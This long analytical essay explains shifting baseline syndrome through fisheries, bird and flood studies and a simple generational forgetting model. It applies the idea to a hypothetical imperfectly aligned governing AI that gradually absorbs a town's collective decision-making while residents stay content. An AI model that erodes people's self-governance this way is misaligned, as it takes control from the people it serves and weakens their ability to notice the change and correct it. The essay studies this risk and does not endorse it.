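# Shifting baseline syndrome under a governing AI: how generations could forget what was lost, and whether records can remind them

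## The idea from fisheries, and what a governing AI is

In shifting baseline syndrome, each generation judges losses and gains only against the state it first knew, its baseline, so the standard for what is normal falls over time. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the syndrome in 1995 in a one-page essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". Ecologists and conservationists adopted the idea, and other writers have since applied it to oil spills, disaster planning and the study of how people use plants. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, counted 1,560 citations of Pauly's essay.

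Pauly argued that his fellow fisheries scientists use the fish stocks at the start of their careers as a baseline and measure every later change from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. Each scientist may correctly record thirty years of decline and hide nothing, but that record leaves out the decline before those years, and the decline afterwards is left for others to measure. The total decline can therefore be enormous over four careers even if it looks modest in each one.

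The error affects law as well as science. In a later essay for The Solutions Journal, Pauly wrote that in many cases the law requires managers to rebuild a fish population to its level of, say, 20 years ago, even though fishing had already reduced it by then from its level of 50 years ago. A manager who reaches such a target can honestly report success. Pauly wrote that people can appreciate how much life the sea and the land have lost only by combining the declines that successive generations noted.

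Combining them is difficult because there are no surveys for most of the past. The evidence is old people's stories, travellers' remarks and photographs of catches, which is why the title of the 1995 essay includes the word "anecdotes". In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly said that anyone who wants to fight the loss of knowledge about the past has to rely on information from the past, which many fisheries scientists dismiss as anecdotal. They have some reason to, since people tend to remember fish as bigger than they were, and a manager who set a recovery target from a grandfather's best day could get it badly wrong. But scientists who discard the stories are left with the years for which good data exist, and there is no particular reason to think those years were normal.

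In *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, a talk to a New Zealand fisheries symposium, Pauly (2016) showed photographs from the work of the ecologist Loren McClenachan of anglers with their trophies at Key West, Florida, in 1956, in the 1980s and in 2007. The trophies get smaller, but the anglers look no sadder. Over the picture from the 1980s, Pauly wrote "They are still happy and proud". People smile for cameras and pose on their good days, so the photographs illustrate shifting baseline syndrome but do not test it. Still, they make it hard to treat the anglers' contentment as a sign that fish stocks are healthy.

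### Murray cod and Houston

Other people had noticed parts of this before Pauly or alongside him. In October 1900 the authorities in South Australia collected evidence about fishing on the River Murray, including fishers' answers to whether the supply of Murray cod, a large freshwater fish, was the "same as before" or "falling off". Dannevig and Stead (1903) published extracts with notes in *Murray Cod fisheries*. H. C. Dannevig, then Superintendent of Fisheries Investigations in Australia, noticed that the answers changed evenly with age, presumably meaning that older men were more likely to say the cod were falling off. Alleway and colleagues quote his conclusion that the pattern "brings out very plainly how matters are drifting" with the natural supply of the fish. He does not seem to have thought it needed much explaining.

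The river's history fits that reading. According to Charles Sturt University's *Hungry gold miners created Victoria’s Murray cod fisheries, and there’s still issues*, a disillusioned gold miner named Joseph Waldo Rice and five others set up a fishing company on the Murray system in 1855. A correspondent for the *Argus* judged that they could never exhaust the fish. Within a few decades, hundreds of fishermen were working the river and sending away many thousands of fish. A fisher aged sixty in 1900 was fifteen when Rice's company began, while one aged twenty-five had probably known the river only after hundreds of fishermen had worked it.

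Dannevig and Pauly drew different lessons from the same kind of disagreement. Pauly took a young observer who sees nothing wrong as a warning that observers can misjudge what has changed. Dannevig reasoned that if the old and the young differ in this regular way, something has probably happened to the fish. His method costs almost nothing and needs no survey from the past. But it works only while people who knew the earlier river are still alive, and only if somebody asks them and the young the same question.

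In the year of Pauly's essay, the psychologists Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman published interviews with 72 children in the first, third and fifth grades, all from a poor, inner-city Black community in Houston, Texas. They asked the children what they knew about environmental problems, whether they talked about them at home, and what they thought of a made-up case of someone polluting a waterway. Most of the children thought polluting the water was morally wrong. Kahn (2015), in *Environmental Amnesia*, recalls that two-thirds of them said they knew about air and water pollution, and that they could often explain it well, but only one-third thought Houston had any. Houston was among the most polluted cities in the United States, with refineries that the children could smell on many days and bayous that carried sewage.

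Kahn's explanation is that people recognize a place as dirty by comparing it with a cleaner one, and these children had hardly seen a cleaner one. Kahn (2002), in *Children’s Affiliations with Nature*, called the problem "environmental generational amnesia". The explanation is plausible, but the figures he reports do not settle it. A seven-year-old may instead have learned "pollution" at school as a word for something that happens elsewhere. The interviews also took place at one time, so they do not show whether the children's parents or grandparents had held Houston to a higher standard. Still, the study gives a case where people had the concept and cared about the value but failed to apply either to the place where they lived. This suggests that a society could go on teaching its children to prize something and leave them unable to see that they have little of it.

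### Two ways of forgetting, and what does not count

Forgetting can happen from one generation to the next or within one person's lifetime. Generational amnesia happens when the young never knew the earlier state and nobody told them about it. In an example from the Solutions Journal essay, a young student of wildlife today may marvel at the number of bears and wolves in Alaska without knowing that such numbers were once common in the rest of the mainland United States. The student does not miss the animals elsewhere, and may even object to bringing them back.

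Personal amnesia occurs within one person's lifetime, as they forget how things used to be and update their sense of what is normal. Pauly's example is smoking indoors, which was everywhere in the 1960s. Many people who sat through it daily now cannot understand how they stood it.

The two kinds need different remedies. The obvious remedy for generational amnesia is for older people to tell younger people what the earlier state was like. Personal amnesia undermines this remedy, because the older people have themselves adjusted to the change. Field researchers have had trouble determining how common either kind is outside the examples.

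The smoking case also shows why the syndrome is hard to define, because few people regret the end of smoky restaurants. Pauly calls such changes positive shifts in the baseline, and his other examples are votes for women and the end of the belief that God appoints kings. But if every change in what people take for granted counted as the syndrome, the term would cover all of history and be useless for diagnosis. It stays useful if it requires two things: something people cared about has really declined, and their sense of what is normal has declined with it. Fishers who know that the river is emptier have suffered a loss, but their baseline hasn't shifted. When people came to expect restaurants without smoke, their baseline did shift, but only because they had changed their tastes or their minds, and nothing they cared about had declined.

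The first condition is easy to state for fish, because the number of cod does not depend on what anyone thinks of them. It is harder to state for customs. If a village stops holding its summer fair, the fair has certainly declined, but an outsider could not tell whether the villagers had lost something or changed their taste. That depends on whether the people who are content without the fair could compare life with and without it. Villagers who knew the fair, weighed it against other ways to spend the day and let it go have changed their taste. If their grandchildren are content because they have never heard of a fair, their contentment is very weak evidence about whether the fair was worth keeping. Many real cases will mix the two.

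Alleway and colleagues observe that whoever sets a baseline also decides when things begin to matter, and may imply that whatever came earlier does not. They cite the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose, who wrote of a "Year Zero" in frontier thinking, in which settlers dated the land's history from their own arrival and so left out the Indigenous people who had looked after it. An analyst who sets the baseline too late will miss a loss, as Pauly's colleagues did, while one who romanticizes the past will find losses that never occurred. A low baseline can also make a recovery look like a problem. Alleway and colleagues note that people have mistaken returning species for invasive or overabundant ones.

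### The governing AI and the town

Kahn ends his account of the Houston children with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground and a single global Machine provides for all their needs. A son speaks to his mother through it and begs her to visit him in person. She thinks he looks sad but cannot be sure, because the Machine does not transmit fine shades of expression. It gives only a general idea of people, "good enough for all practical purposes". Kahn fears that people who live with such substitutes will come to believe that good enough is all there is, and will forget the rest. He is writing about nature and its technological imitations, and neither he nor Pauly discusses machines that govern. Applying the syndrome to a society run by an AI is an inference from their work, and it needs its own justification.

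In this report, a governing AI is an AI system that runs a society's institutions. Suppose it is well-meaning but not perfectly aligned. AI researchers call a system aligned when its aims match what the people it serves want and value. This AI was built to serve the residents and mostly does, but its aims leave out or underrate something they cared about. The result is erosion, a gradual decline in a practice, ability or value that people at the start cared about. A sudden loss, such as the abolition of elections, would be easier to deal with because everyone alive at the time would remember what came before and could use it as a baseline.

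Suppose that before the AI, a town's residents settled their common affairs together. They argued in meetings over the bus routes and which road to mend first, sat on committees about the school, voted on the budget and grumbled about the result. The AI takes over the bus timetable, then the road repairs, then the allocation of school places, and in time most of the budget. It does each of these well, probably better than the committees did. Residents are still free to hold meetings, but they have less and less to decide at them.

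Suppose a town's practice of deciding things together has a strength of 100 in the year the AI takes over. This number combines how often residents meet to settle a question that binds them all, how many of them come, and whether the outcome depends on what they say there. Suppose also that the practice loses a fifth of its remaining strength with each generation, while the residents of every generation stay content. The buses run, the roads are good, and residents would tell a pollster that they have enough say in how the town is run.

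The town is hypothetical, and its rate of decline, a fifth, is a round figure chosen to keep the sums easy. Nobody has measured how fast such a practice would fade, or whether it would. The starting value of 100 is also an arbitrary baseline, since the founding residents may already have been worse at governing themselves than their grandparents. The example assumes that the practice has declined and that the first residents cared about it, which would be the hardest things to establish in a real town. Assuming both isolates the problem of noticing the decline.

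Dannevig could compare old men's answers about the cod with young men's. For a while, a curious person could do the same in the town by asking the people who came of age before the AI, who remember the meetings. But some of them will have got used to the new arrangements, and after a few decades the rest will be dead. Each later cohort (the people who come of age at about the same time) finds a town that works and takes it as the baseline. Someone may have made a founding record, a store of texts, surveys and other evidence of what people valued when the AI took over, but it helps only if somebody thinks to open it. If every living resident is content with how much say they have, it is hard to see who would notice that residents once had more, or what they would compare the present with.

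## How well the forgetting has been measured

Ecologists accepted Pauly's idea well before anyone had tested it with numbers. Ten years after his essay, Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, tried to test it on a Mexican coast where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years. They randomly selected 108 fishers from 11 communities: 40 aged 15 to 30, 34 aged 31 to 54, and 34 over 55. They asked which species and fishing sites had been depleted, and how many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, each person had caught on their best day ever.

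The old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted sites as the young ones. On their best days, they had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper. The researchers found no sign that the young were seeing species and sites decline more slowly than the old had. Yet few young fishers appreciated that large species had ever been common or that waters near the shore had once been productive, although people who remembered both were still alive.

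Old fishers could name five times as many depleted species simply because they have had more time to watch species disappear, so that gap doesn't show that the young are wrong about the past. The best-day question also favours the old, who have more days to choose from and have had longer to exaggerate their catch. It is hard to explain a 25-fold difference this way, though that figure is the top of the range, not the typical gap. Young fishers' beliefs about the past are more direct evidence of the syndrome. A young fisher who says he has rarely seen a big grouper is describing his own life correctly, but if he says big grouper were always rare, he has mistaken a depleted sea for a normal one.

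*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of older beach-net fishers recognized one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. In the northern Gulf of California, *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* reports that older fishers saw a larger fall in abundance since 1970 than younger ones did. This comparison is fairer than one between whole careers because everyone's answer refers to the same starting year. But fishers born after 1970 could only guess what the sea was like then or repeat what they had heard, so the gap mostly shows that older fishers had passed on little of what they knew, or that younger ones hadn't believed them.

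Official figures do not always show who is right. In Magdalena-Almejas Bay, also in northwestern Mexico, only fishers over 55 perceived a drastic drop in the numbers of groupers and other large fish. *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluate the status of large...* notes that catches there had risen by 225% in 13 years, so anyone who looked only at the landings would have agreed with the younger fishers. But by the fishers' own estimates, the greatest weight they had caught had fallen by 57% over four decades. Catches can rise because there are more fish or because more people are working harder to catch what is left.

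### Photographs and prices

Photographs don't become exaggerated over time, as stories can. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan measured the fish in the Key West pictures that Pauly showed in his talk. One professional photographer took the older pictures, which show the largest fish that passengers on two companies' boats brought back each day. The same companies were still hanging up the day's largest fish in 2007, when McClenachan took her own pictures at the docks. The display boards were still the same height, so she could use them as a ruler, and she measured 1,275 fish.

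| Period | Fish measured | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1960 | 424 | 91.7 cm |
| 1965–1979 | 400 | 90.0 cm |
| 1980–1985 | 41 | 59.5 cm |
| 2007 | 410 | 42.4 cm |

The average trophy weighed an estimated 19.9 kg at the start and 2.3 kg at the end. Most of that drop came from a change in the kinds of fish people caught. In the late 1950s large groupers made up two-thirds of the weight on the boards, but by 2007 most of the trophies were small snappers. Within most groups, individual fish had not become significantly smaller, though the average shark had shrunk by half. Some of the large groupers were missing in 2007 because regulators had banned keeping them, but the decline remained significant when McClenachan excluded the protected species. The reef had already been fished commercially before her first photographs, with boats targeting reef sharks in the 1930s and 1940s and large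 groupers since at least the 1880s.

The fares advertised in the photographs, which McClenachan adjusted for inflation, stayed between $40 and $48 per person for a day's fishing, in 2007 dollars, throughout the half-century. Passenger numbers, surveyed from 1982 to 2006, showed no significant change. Economists would normally expect people to pay less for a worse product or stop buying it. McClenachan takes the steady demand as a sign that the baseline had shifted among sport fishers, but adds that the observation needs further analysis.

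The photographs are about as good as evidence of decline gets, but the evidence about what customers thought of it is indirect, because nobody asked them. Some may have known about the giant groupers of the 1950s and wanted a day on the water anyway. Fares also depend on operators' costs and the number of competing boats. Still, fares and passenger numbers, the figures a tourist board would look at first, can hold steady while the fish shrink to about an eighth of their former weight.

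### Checking memories against counts

Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, set two conditions for claiming the syndrome. The environment must really have changed, because otherwise a researcher could mistake nostalgia for knowledge. The changes that people report must also be consistent with independent data, because older people may be remembering a different decline from the one that took place. Only when both conditions are met does a difference between old and young, or between experienced and inexperienced people, count as a sign of generational amnesia.

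Britain has long-running counts of its birds, whereas few coasts have fish counts that go back fifty years. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues used the bird counts to check 330 people's questionnaire answers about ten species. The researchers asked people which birds were common now and which had been common when they were 18, then compared each person's answers with the records for those dates. The species were ordinary ones such as the goldfinch, the blue tit and the house sparrow, according to *Younger generation fail to notice environmental decline due to generational amnesia* (2020), a press release from Royal Holloway, where the lead author, Lizzie Jones, was a doctoral student.

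Older participants agreed with the records significantly better than younger ones. This is stronger evidence than the Mexican interviews because it gives some assurance that older people were not simply exaggerating. Older people were also more likely to see a need for conservation action for three declining species. Of these studies, this result comes closest to showing that a lower baseline changes what people want done. But it covers only three species, and older people may worry more about garden birds for reasons unrelated to memory, such as spending more time in gardens.

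Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that the number of birds participants could recognize by sight predicted their understanding of population trends even better than age did. Participants said they had gained this understanding from their own experience or from books. A young person who knows birds may therefore have a better idea of the past than an old person who does not. That is encouraging, because a society can teach people about birds. Some of the apparent difference between generations may also be a difference in knowledge that people acquire as they get older.

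In *Species changes are being misperceived*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues asked people who had at some time lived or worked in Germany's Black Forest how ten bird and eight tree species had changed since the respondents were 18. They compared the answers with forestry statistics and bird surveys going back to the 1960s, counting only species that the respondent could identify from a picture. The answers were wrong in 66% of cases. The most common error, which the researchers call change blindness, was reporting no change when the records showed one. People were more accurate about declines than about increases.

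Part of the 66% comes from the thresholds the researchers chose. They counted a tree species as changed if the area it covered had changed by more than 5%, and few walkers would notice a wood growing from 100 hectares to 106. For birds the threshold was 20%, which is easier to defend. Change blindness is also not quite the same as personal amnesia. The questionnaire cannot distinguish a respondent who noticed the woodpeckers at 18 and has since forgotten them from one who never paid them any attention.

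Still, the finding about increases matters, because if people overlook gains more readily than losses, inattention can hide improvement as well as decline. The town's residents might come to take the good roads and punctual buses for granted, just as they take the empty meetings for granted. An account of the governing AI that considered only forgotten losses would leave out the problems people had forgotten, such as potholes.

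### Managers who showed no gap

Jones later interviewed people who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England and did not find the effect. This matters a good deal because Pauly's original complaint was about professionals.

In her doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Jones (2021) asked 44 professionals and volunteers about six bird species at their local reserves. They gave their views on how many birds there were now, the most there had ever been, how many there ought to be, how the population had changed over the long term, and how high a priority the species was for conservation. Jones then compared more experienced people with less experienced ones in pairs. If the syndrome were present, the less experienced people should have given lower maximum and target numbers. Experience made no significant difference to views of the current, maximum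 or target numbers for any of the six species.

Because a null result from 44 people could reflect too small a sample, Jones ran a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study would need to detect an effect of a given size. A larger sample might have made some of the differences statistically significant, but they were so small that they would hardly have mattered in practice. The influence of experience on conservation priority varied by species, and only one of the six showed a pattern that suggested amnesia. In that case the baseline seemed to be lifting. Jones concluded that the syndrome may be a less serious threat to conservation management than people had first thought.

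The power analysis takes its effect sizes from the same 44 people, so if their answers happened to understate the true difference, the analysis will too. Elsewhere in the thesis, Jones describes range restriction, the weakening of a statistical relationship when a sample covers only part of the range of interest. Comparing samples of the public with wider and narrower ranges, she found that a restricted sample could need up to 45% more participants to reach the same statistical power. People who all work on nature reserves may well be such a sample. But a gap as wide as the fivefold one in the Gulf of California would have shown up even among 44 people. The interviews therefore make a large effect in this group unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

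The managers may have differed from the fishers because old and new staff on a reserve consult the same counts and work to the same written targets, so newcomers get their idea of a normal population from records as much as from their first season of watching birds. That would fit the finding that knowledge of birds mattered more than age among the general public, and it would suggest that documents can help preserve a baseline. But the interviews did not test this explanation, and people who choose to work with birds may just pay more attention to them.

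### Many ages, one date

The result from the English managers is in the minority. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, found 73 studies from 30 countries that compared people of different ages or levels of experience, with 77 separate measures of perception. Older people held the higher baseline on 55 measures and younger people on 9, while the other 13 were unclear or conflicting. Excluding those 13, 86% are in the direction the syndrome predicts. Agreement was almost unanimous in research on the depletion of natural resources, most of it about fisheries (22 out of 23), and weaker in research on climate change (24 out of 31).

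The percentage is less precise than it looks. The studies differed too much for Soga and Gaston to pool them, so they counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. The average study scored 2 out of 5 for quality, and only half accounted for any factor besides age that might explain the difference, such as gender. Soga and Gaston also suspect that fisheries researchers who looked for an age effect and found none may not have published. Many studies asked how much people thought things had changed, which Soga and Gaston accept is a less direct measure than asking what people regard as normal. Older farmers, for example, may report more change in rainfall than younger ones only because they are describing a longer period.

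Like the South Australian inquiry of 1900, all 73 studies are also weakened by having questioned everyone at roughly the same time. In such a survey, a person's age fixes their year of birth, so the researcher cannot separate the effect of being old from the effect of having been born early. Suppose 70-year-olds describe a past with many more birds than 20-year-olds do. There may have been a real decline that the young never heard about, which would be shifting baseline syndrome. The old may be misremembering, which researchers call memory illusion. Or each generation may start out knowing little about birds and learn more as it ages. In that case, surveys in 1950 and 2080 would find the same gap, while the baseline of the population as a whole stayed the same.

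Independent records deal with the second possibility fairly well, as in the British bird study, but most of the 73 studies had no detailed records for their own sites. Soga and Gaston argue that memory illusion is unlikely to have distorted the overall picture much, because nearly all of the research took place where the environment really was deteriorating. Their argument is reasonable for the direction of change, but it does not show that older people remember correctly how much was lost. Records also do not rule out the third possibility. To do that, researchers would have to ask a group of 20-year-olds today and a new group of 20-year-olds in thirty years the same questions, and count the birds both times. Soga and Gaston found no study that followed perceptions over time.

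There is good evidence that, where nature has declined, older people usually describe a richer past than younger people do, and some evidence that the older people are closer to the truth. It is plausible that what a whole population regards as normal sinks from one generation to the next, though nobody has observed this as it happened. Young fishers' belief that big fish were always rare is hard to explain otherwise. There is less support for the idea that lower expectations then weaken protection. Evidence from three British bird species and from fares in Key West supports it, but evidence from Jones's managers counts against it. Personal amnesia is harder to establish, because a researcher has to show that the person once knew what they have forgotten.

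### Why values are harder to test

Most of this research is about things someone could in principle have counted. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, a review of 84 articles on how people use plants, comes a little closer to studying customs. It found some evidence of the syndrome in 54% of the articles, consisting of differences in knowledge between generations and reports that plants had become scarcer, but most of these articles mentioned it only in passing. Another 37% offered no evidence, generally because the researchers had not considered how abundant the plants were. Old and young people shared their knowledge widely in only 7%. But even when a remedy falls out of use, a botanist can still check whether the plant grows there.

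Researchers in the town would have less to work with. To meet the first of Papworth's conditions, they would need evidence, other than opinions, that the residents' practice of deciding things together had declined. Minutes would show how often residents met, how many came and, with patient reading, how often their decisions were binding. But unlike weighing a grouper, combining these records into one index, set at 100 in the first year, would require deciding how much an evening on the school committee counts against a vote on the budget. A resident who thought the committee a waste of time would give it less weight.

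The trouble is worse for what residents cared about, because the main evidence is what they say. At the supposed rate of decline, the practice falls from 100 to 64 in two generations, but polls asking each contented cohort about its say in the town would show no decline. The meaning of "having a say" may also change, from voting on the budget for a founder to rating the bus service for her grandson.

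Measuring the loss takes a count as well as the memories of the oldest residents, especially since people tend to think morals have declined whether or not they have. For fish, archives can correct that kind of error, and ecologists already use them to set restoration targets. For values, it is less clear what archives would correct. Old catch records can show that a young fisher is mistaken to think big grouper were always rare, but a young resident who says town meetings don't matter to her hasn't got any fact wrong.

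She could still be wrong about the history. If she believes that the residents never ran the school or argued over the roads, the minutes would prove her wrong, just as old catch records would the fisher. Researchers can therefore test that part of the syndrome, even for a custom. They could ask each new cohort, at the same age, the same questions about how the town used to govern itself, and check the answers against the documents. Steadily worse answers would be good evidence of generational amnesia about the practice, but would not show whether the young, had they known, would have wanted the meetings back.

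## How a loss disappears from view over several generations

Even if everyone in the town is honest about the past and the old are willing to talk about it, each cohort will end up with a lower baseline than the one before. The model below uses simple arithmetic to show how much lower. It is an illustration made up for the town. It does not come from the ecological literature, and nobody has fitted it to data.

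Let V be the strength of the town's practice of deciding things together, which starts at 100, and let q be the fraction of it that survives each generation, 0.8 in the town. Number the cohorts from 0, the founders, who came of age as the AI took over, and let B(c) be the baseline of cohort c. The founders' baseline is 100. Everyone after them has two guides to what is normal, the town they can see and the account their elders give them, and the model takes a weighted average of the two:

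B(c) = (1 − w) × V(c) + w × B(c − 1)

V(c) is the strength of the practice when cohort c comes of age, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the young give to their elders' account. If w is 0, they rely only on what they see, and if w is 1, they adopt their elders' baseline unchanged. The elders pass on B(c − 1), the sense of normal they formed in their own youth from what they saw and heard, rather than the founders' figure of 100.

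When a cohort comes of age, the loss it perceives is the gap between its baseline and the town it sees, as a share of the baseline: 1 − V(c)/B(c). The true loss is the gap between the town and 100. Here w is 0.3, so young people trust their own eyes a little more than twice as much as they trust their elders. No evidence supports that particular value.

| Cohort | Strength V | Baseline B | True loss | Perceived loss |
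|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 80 | 86 | 20% | 7% |
| 2 | 64 | 70.6 | 36% | 9% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 57.0 | 49% | 10% |
| 4 | 41.0 | 45.8 | 59% | 11% |
| 5 | 32.8 | 36.7 | 67% | 11% |

The first cohort sees 80 and hears about 100, so its baseline is 86 and it thinks 7% of the practice has gone. The second cohort sees 64 but hears about 86. After five generations the town has lost two-thirds of the practice, while young people think it has lost about 11%. If the decline continues for another five, the true loss reaches 89% and the perceived loss is still about 11%.

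The founders' experience fades quickly. It makes up 30% of the first cohort's baseline through the elders' account, 9% of the second's, and about 0.25% of the fifth's.

Older residents notice more than this if they keep the baseline of their youth. A generation after the fifth cohort comes of age, the practice has shrunk by another fifth, and that cohort perceives a loss of about 29%. A survey of the town would therefore show the same gap between old and young that Soga and Gaston found in most of their studies. But the older residents' estimate would be less than half the true loss, which by then is 74%.

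### Why the perceived loss stops growing

Write k(c) for the ratio of a cohort's baseline to the true state, B(c)/V(c). Dividing the equation by V(c), and using the fact that V(c − 1) is V(c)/q, gives:

k(c) = (1 − w) + (w/q) × k(c − 1)

Between one cohort and the next, the town declines while the elders' baseline stays put, which stretches the ratio by 1/q. The young then give that stretched ratio only a weight of w. When w is less than q, the discounting outweighs the stretching, and the ratio settles where the two balance. Setting k(c) equal to k(c − 1) puts that point at k = q(1 − w)/(q − w). The perceived loss is 1 − 1/k, so it levels off at:

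w(1 − q) / (q(1 − w))

With w at 0.3 and q at 0.8, this is 0.06/0.56, or 10.7%. The result doesn't depend on how long the decline has lasted. The young learn from their elders about only part of the latest loss, and rapidly less about each earlier one.

A slower decline is harder for the people growing up in it to notice, even when the total loss is about the same. Suppose the practice lost only a tenth of its strength per generation, but for ten generations, twice as long as in the first example. It would lose 65% of its strength in all, about as much as in that example, but the perceived loss would level off below 5%, less than half as high as before.

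When w is equal to q or greater, the ratio never settles and the perceived loss climbs towards 100%. These are the results for the town with q at 0.8, where the true loss after five generations is 67%:

| Weight w on the elders' account | Perceived loss after five generations | If the decline never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | stays at 0% |
| 0.3 | 11% | levels off at 11% |
| 0.5 | 23% | levels off at 25% |
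| 0.7 | 41% | levels off at 58% |
| 0.8 | 50% | keeps growing |
| 0.9 | 59% | keeps growing |

With a weight of 0.9, people would remain aware of most of the loss, but the young would have to give nine times as much weight to what they are told as to what they see. People who did that about everything would be hard to persuade when something had improved.

The equation implies that people would underestimate improvements too. If the AI made the roads 20% better every generation, they would be about two and a half times as good after five generations. But with w at 0.3, each new cohort would think them about 7% better than normal.

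### Adding a founding record

Now suppose the town has a founding record, which tells every cohort directly about the state of the practice in the first year. Give it a weight of a, taken from the weight on what the young can see:

B(c) = (1 − w − a) × V(c) + w × B(c − 1) + a × V(0)

With a at 0.1 and w still at 0.3, the perceived loss is about 28% after five generations and about 56% after ten. Without the record, it is 11% in both cases. Even a small weight on the record can make this much difference because the record does not weaken with retelling. By the fifth generation the elders' account has fallen to 54, while the record is still at 100. The baseline can never fall below about 14 (a × 100 divided by 1 − w), so the gap becomes more obvious as the practice declines.

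That may not be soon enough. Suppose residents would demand their meetings back once they felt that a fifth of the practice had gone. With w at 0.3 and no record, no cohort would ever demand them. If the record were added, the fourth cohort would demand them, when the true loss was 59%. With w at 0.9, the second cohort would demand them even without the record, when the true loss was 36%.

The weight a reflects how many people read the record, how well they understand it and how far they believe it. The last term assumes that the text stays the same. If whoever keeps the record rewrites it in each generation to match the present, that term becomes a × V(c), the terms in V(c) combine, and the result is the first equation again, with the same 11%. Residents could read such a record regularly and trust it completely without learning what had been lost.

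### How fast people forget in practice

Nobody has measured w for a custom like the town's meetings. But researchers have studied how quickly people stop comparing the present with the past in other areas, and their results give some idea of which values are plausible.

Elders may lose the baseline of their youth, although the model assumes they keep it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of posts about the weather in each county each week with how far the county's temperatures for that time of year had departed, over the previous 15 years, from their 1981–1990 average. People posted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than it used to be, or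 a hot and humid week hotter. But after more than five years in a row of such cold, people in a county no longer posted more about it. The effect faded even faster for heat, although that estimate is less precise.

From this, Moore and colleagues estimated the baseline people seemed to be using, a weighted average of the weather two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. It is built like B(c), with years in place of generations, and it produces the same kind of ceiling. When they applied it to climate projections for a high-emissions scenario, temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 average over the century but stayed only slightly above the shifting baseline. In 26% of years on average, the weather was cooler than people would have come to expect.

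The town's elders may adjust in the same way. If they have moved a fraction p of the way from their old baseline to the present by the time they talk to the young, w becomes w(1 − p) and the rest of the algebra is unchanged. If they have moved halfway, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.15, and the perceived loss levels off at about 4%.

A person can stop remarking on hot summers and still remember, if asked, that they used to be cooler, so the Twitter data may overstate the forgetting. The researchers also compared counties with different histories rather than following individuals. They suggest that storms, floods and other acute events may be less likely than average temperatures to come to seem normal. People may also remember a meeting where they argued for two hours about a bus route better than an ordinary week's weather.

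Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold, and unusual heat with high humidity, made it worse. The effect on mood remained after five to ten years of repeated exposure, when people had stopped commenting on the temperatures. In the town, residents who no longer thought to complain about their lack of say might still be worse off for it. If so, the harm could be measured in a way that did not depend on their baseline. But it is a guess that empty meetings affect people's mood the way heat does.

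Floods should be easier to remember than temperatures. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied how long people remembered floods by measuring how high they founded settlements above the nearest watercourse. The study covered seven extreme floods of the Vltava river between 1118 and 1845, and 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded in the 25 years before or the 50 years after one of them. For about 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground than before. In the next 25 years, new settlements were about as low as they had been before the flood.

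Many of the founders in the first period had seen the flood themselves, while most in the second would have depended on what older people told them. If the return to the river reflects forgetting, the effective value of w was close to zero, even though people had good reason to pass on the memory of the disaster. Fanta and colleagues conclude that flood memory depends on living witnesses. They note that the historian Jan Vansina put the limit of living memory somewhat later, at no more than three generations.

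The evidence for forgetting is weaker than that conclusion implies. As the researchers acknowledge, the founders may have remembered the floods and decided that the river was worth the risk, since people need water every day and meet an extreme flood only once in several generations. In the model, w would then be high, but the founders would have judged differently what mattered. Settlement heights also rose and fell in the rest of the country, the intended control, probably because many of the floods struck there too. Overall, the share of new settlements inside mapped flood zones did not differ significantly before and after the floods.

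The Czech floods were also recorded in chronicles, but Fanta and colleagues found no sign that written accounts changed ordinary people's behaviour. That would put the weight a near zero for a record that goes unread. The floods of 1342 and 1343 elsewhere in Europe suggest when it might be higher. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* describes 16 flood events, of which only the Magdalena Flood survived in public memory, possibly because local authorities and communities in the German areas put flood marks and plaques on the walls of well-known buildings. One case picked out afterwards can't establish a cause, and the flood's prominence in the chronicles may also have helped. Still, people who pass a mark every day see it without having to look it up. The town has no equivalent of a high-water line, because its meetings lost their importance gradually.

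The psychologist Miles Richardson (2025) reports a much higher figure for transmission between generations in *Modelling Nature Connectedness Within Environmental Systems*. He built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules, to trace how people's sense of connection to nature changed between 1800 and 2020. It starts with 100 families on a grid that goes from 7.3% to 82.7% urban, following American data. Each child's initial connectedness depends partly on the parents' level and partly on how much nature is nearby, then changes slightly each year with exposure to nature.

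Nobody surveyed connectedness in 1800, so Richardson used the frequency in books of 28 words such as "river", "meadow" and "blossom" as a stand-in. In the best fit, parents had a weight of 0.80 and surroundings 0.20, and connectedness fell by 61.5% over the period. The model fitted almost as well when he removed the yearly changes within a lifetime, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. He concluded that transmission from parent to child mainly drove the long decline.

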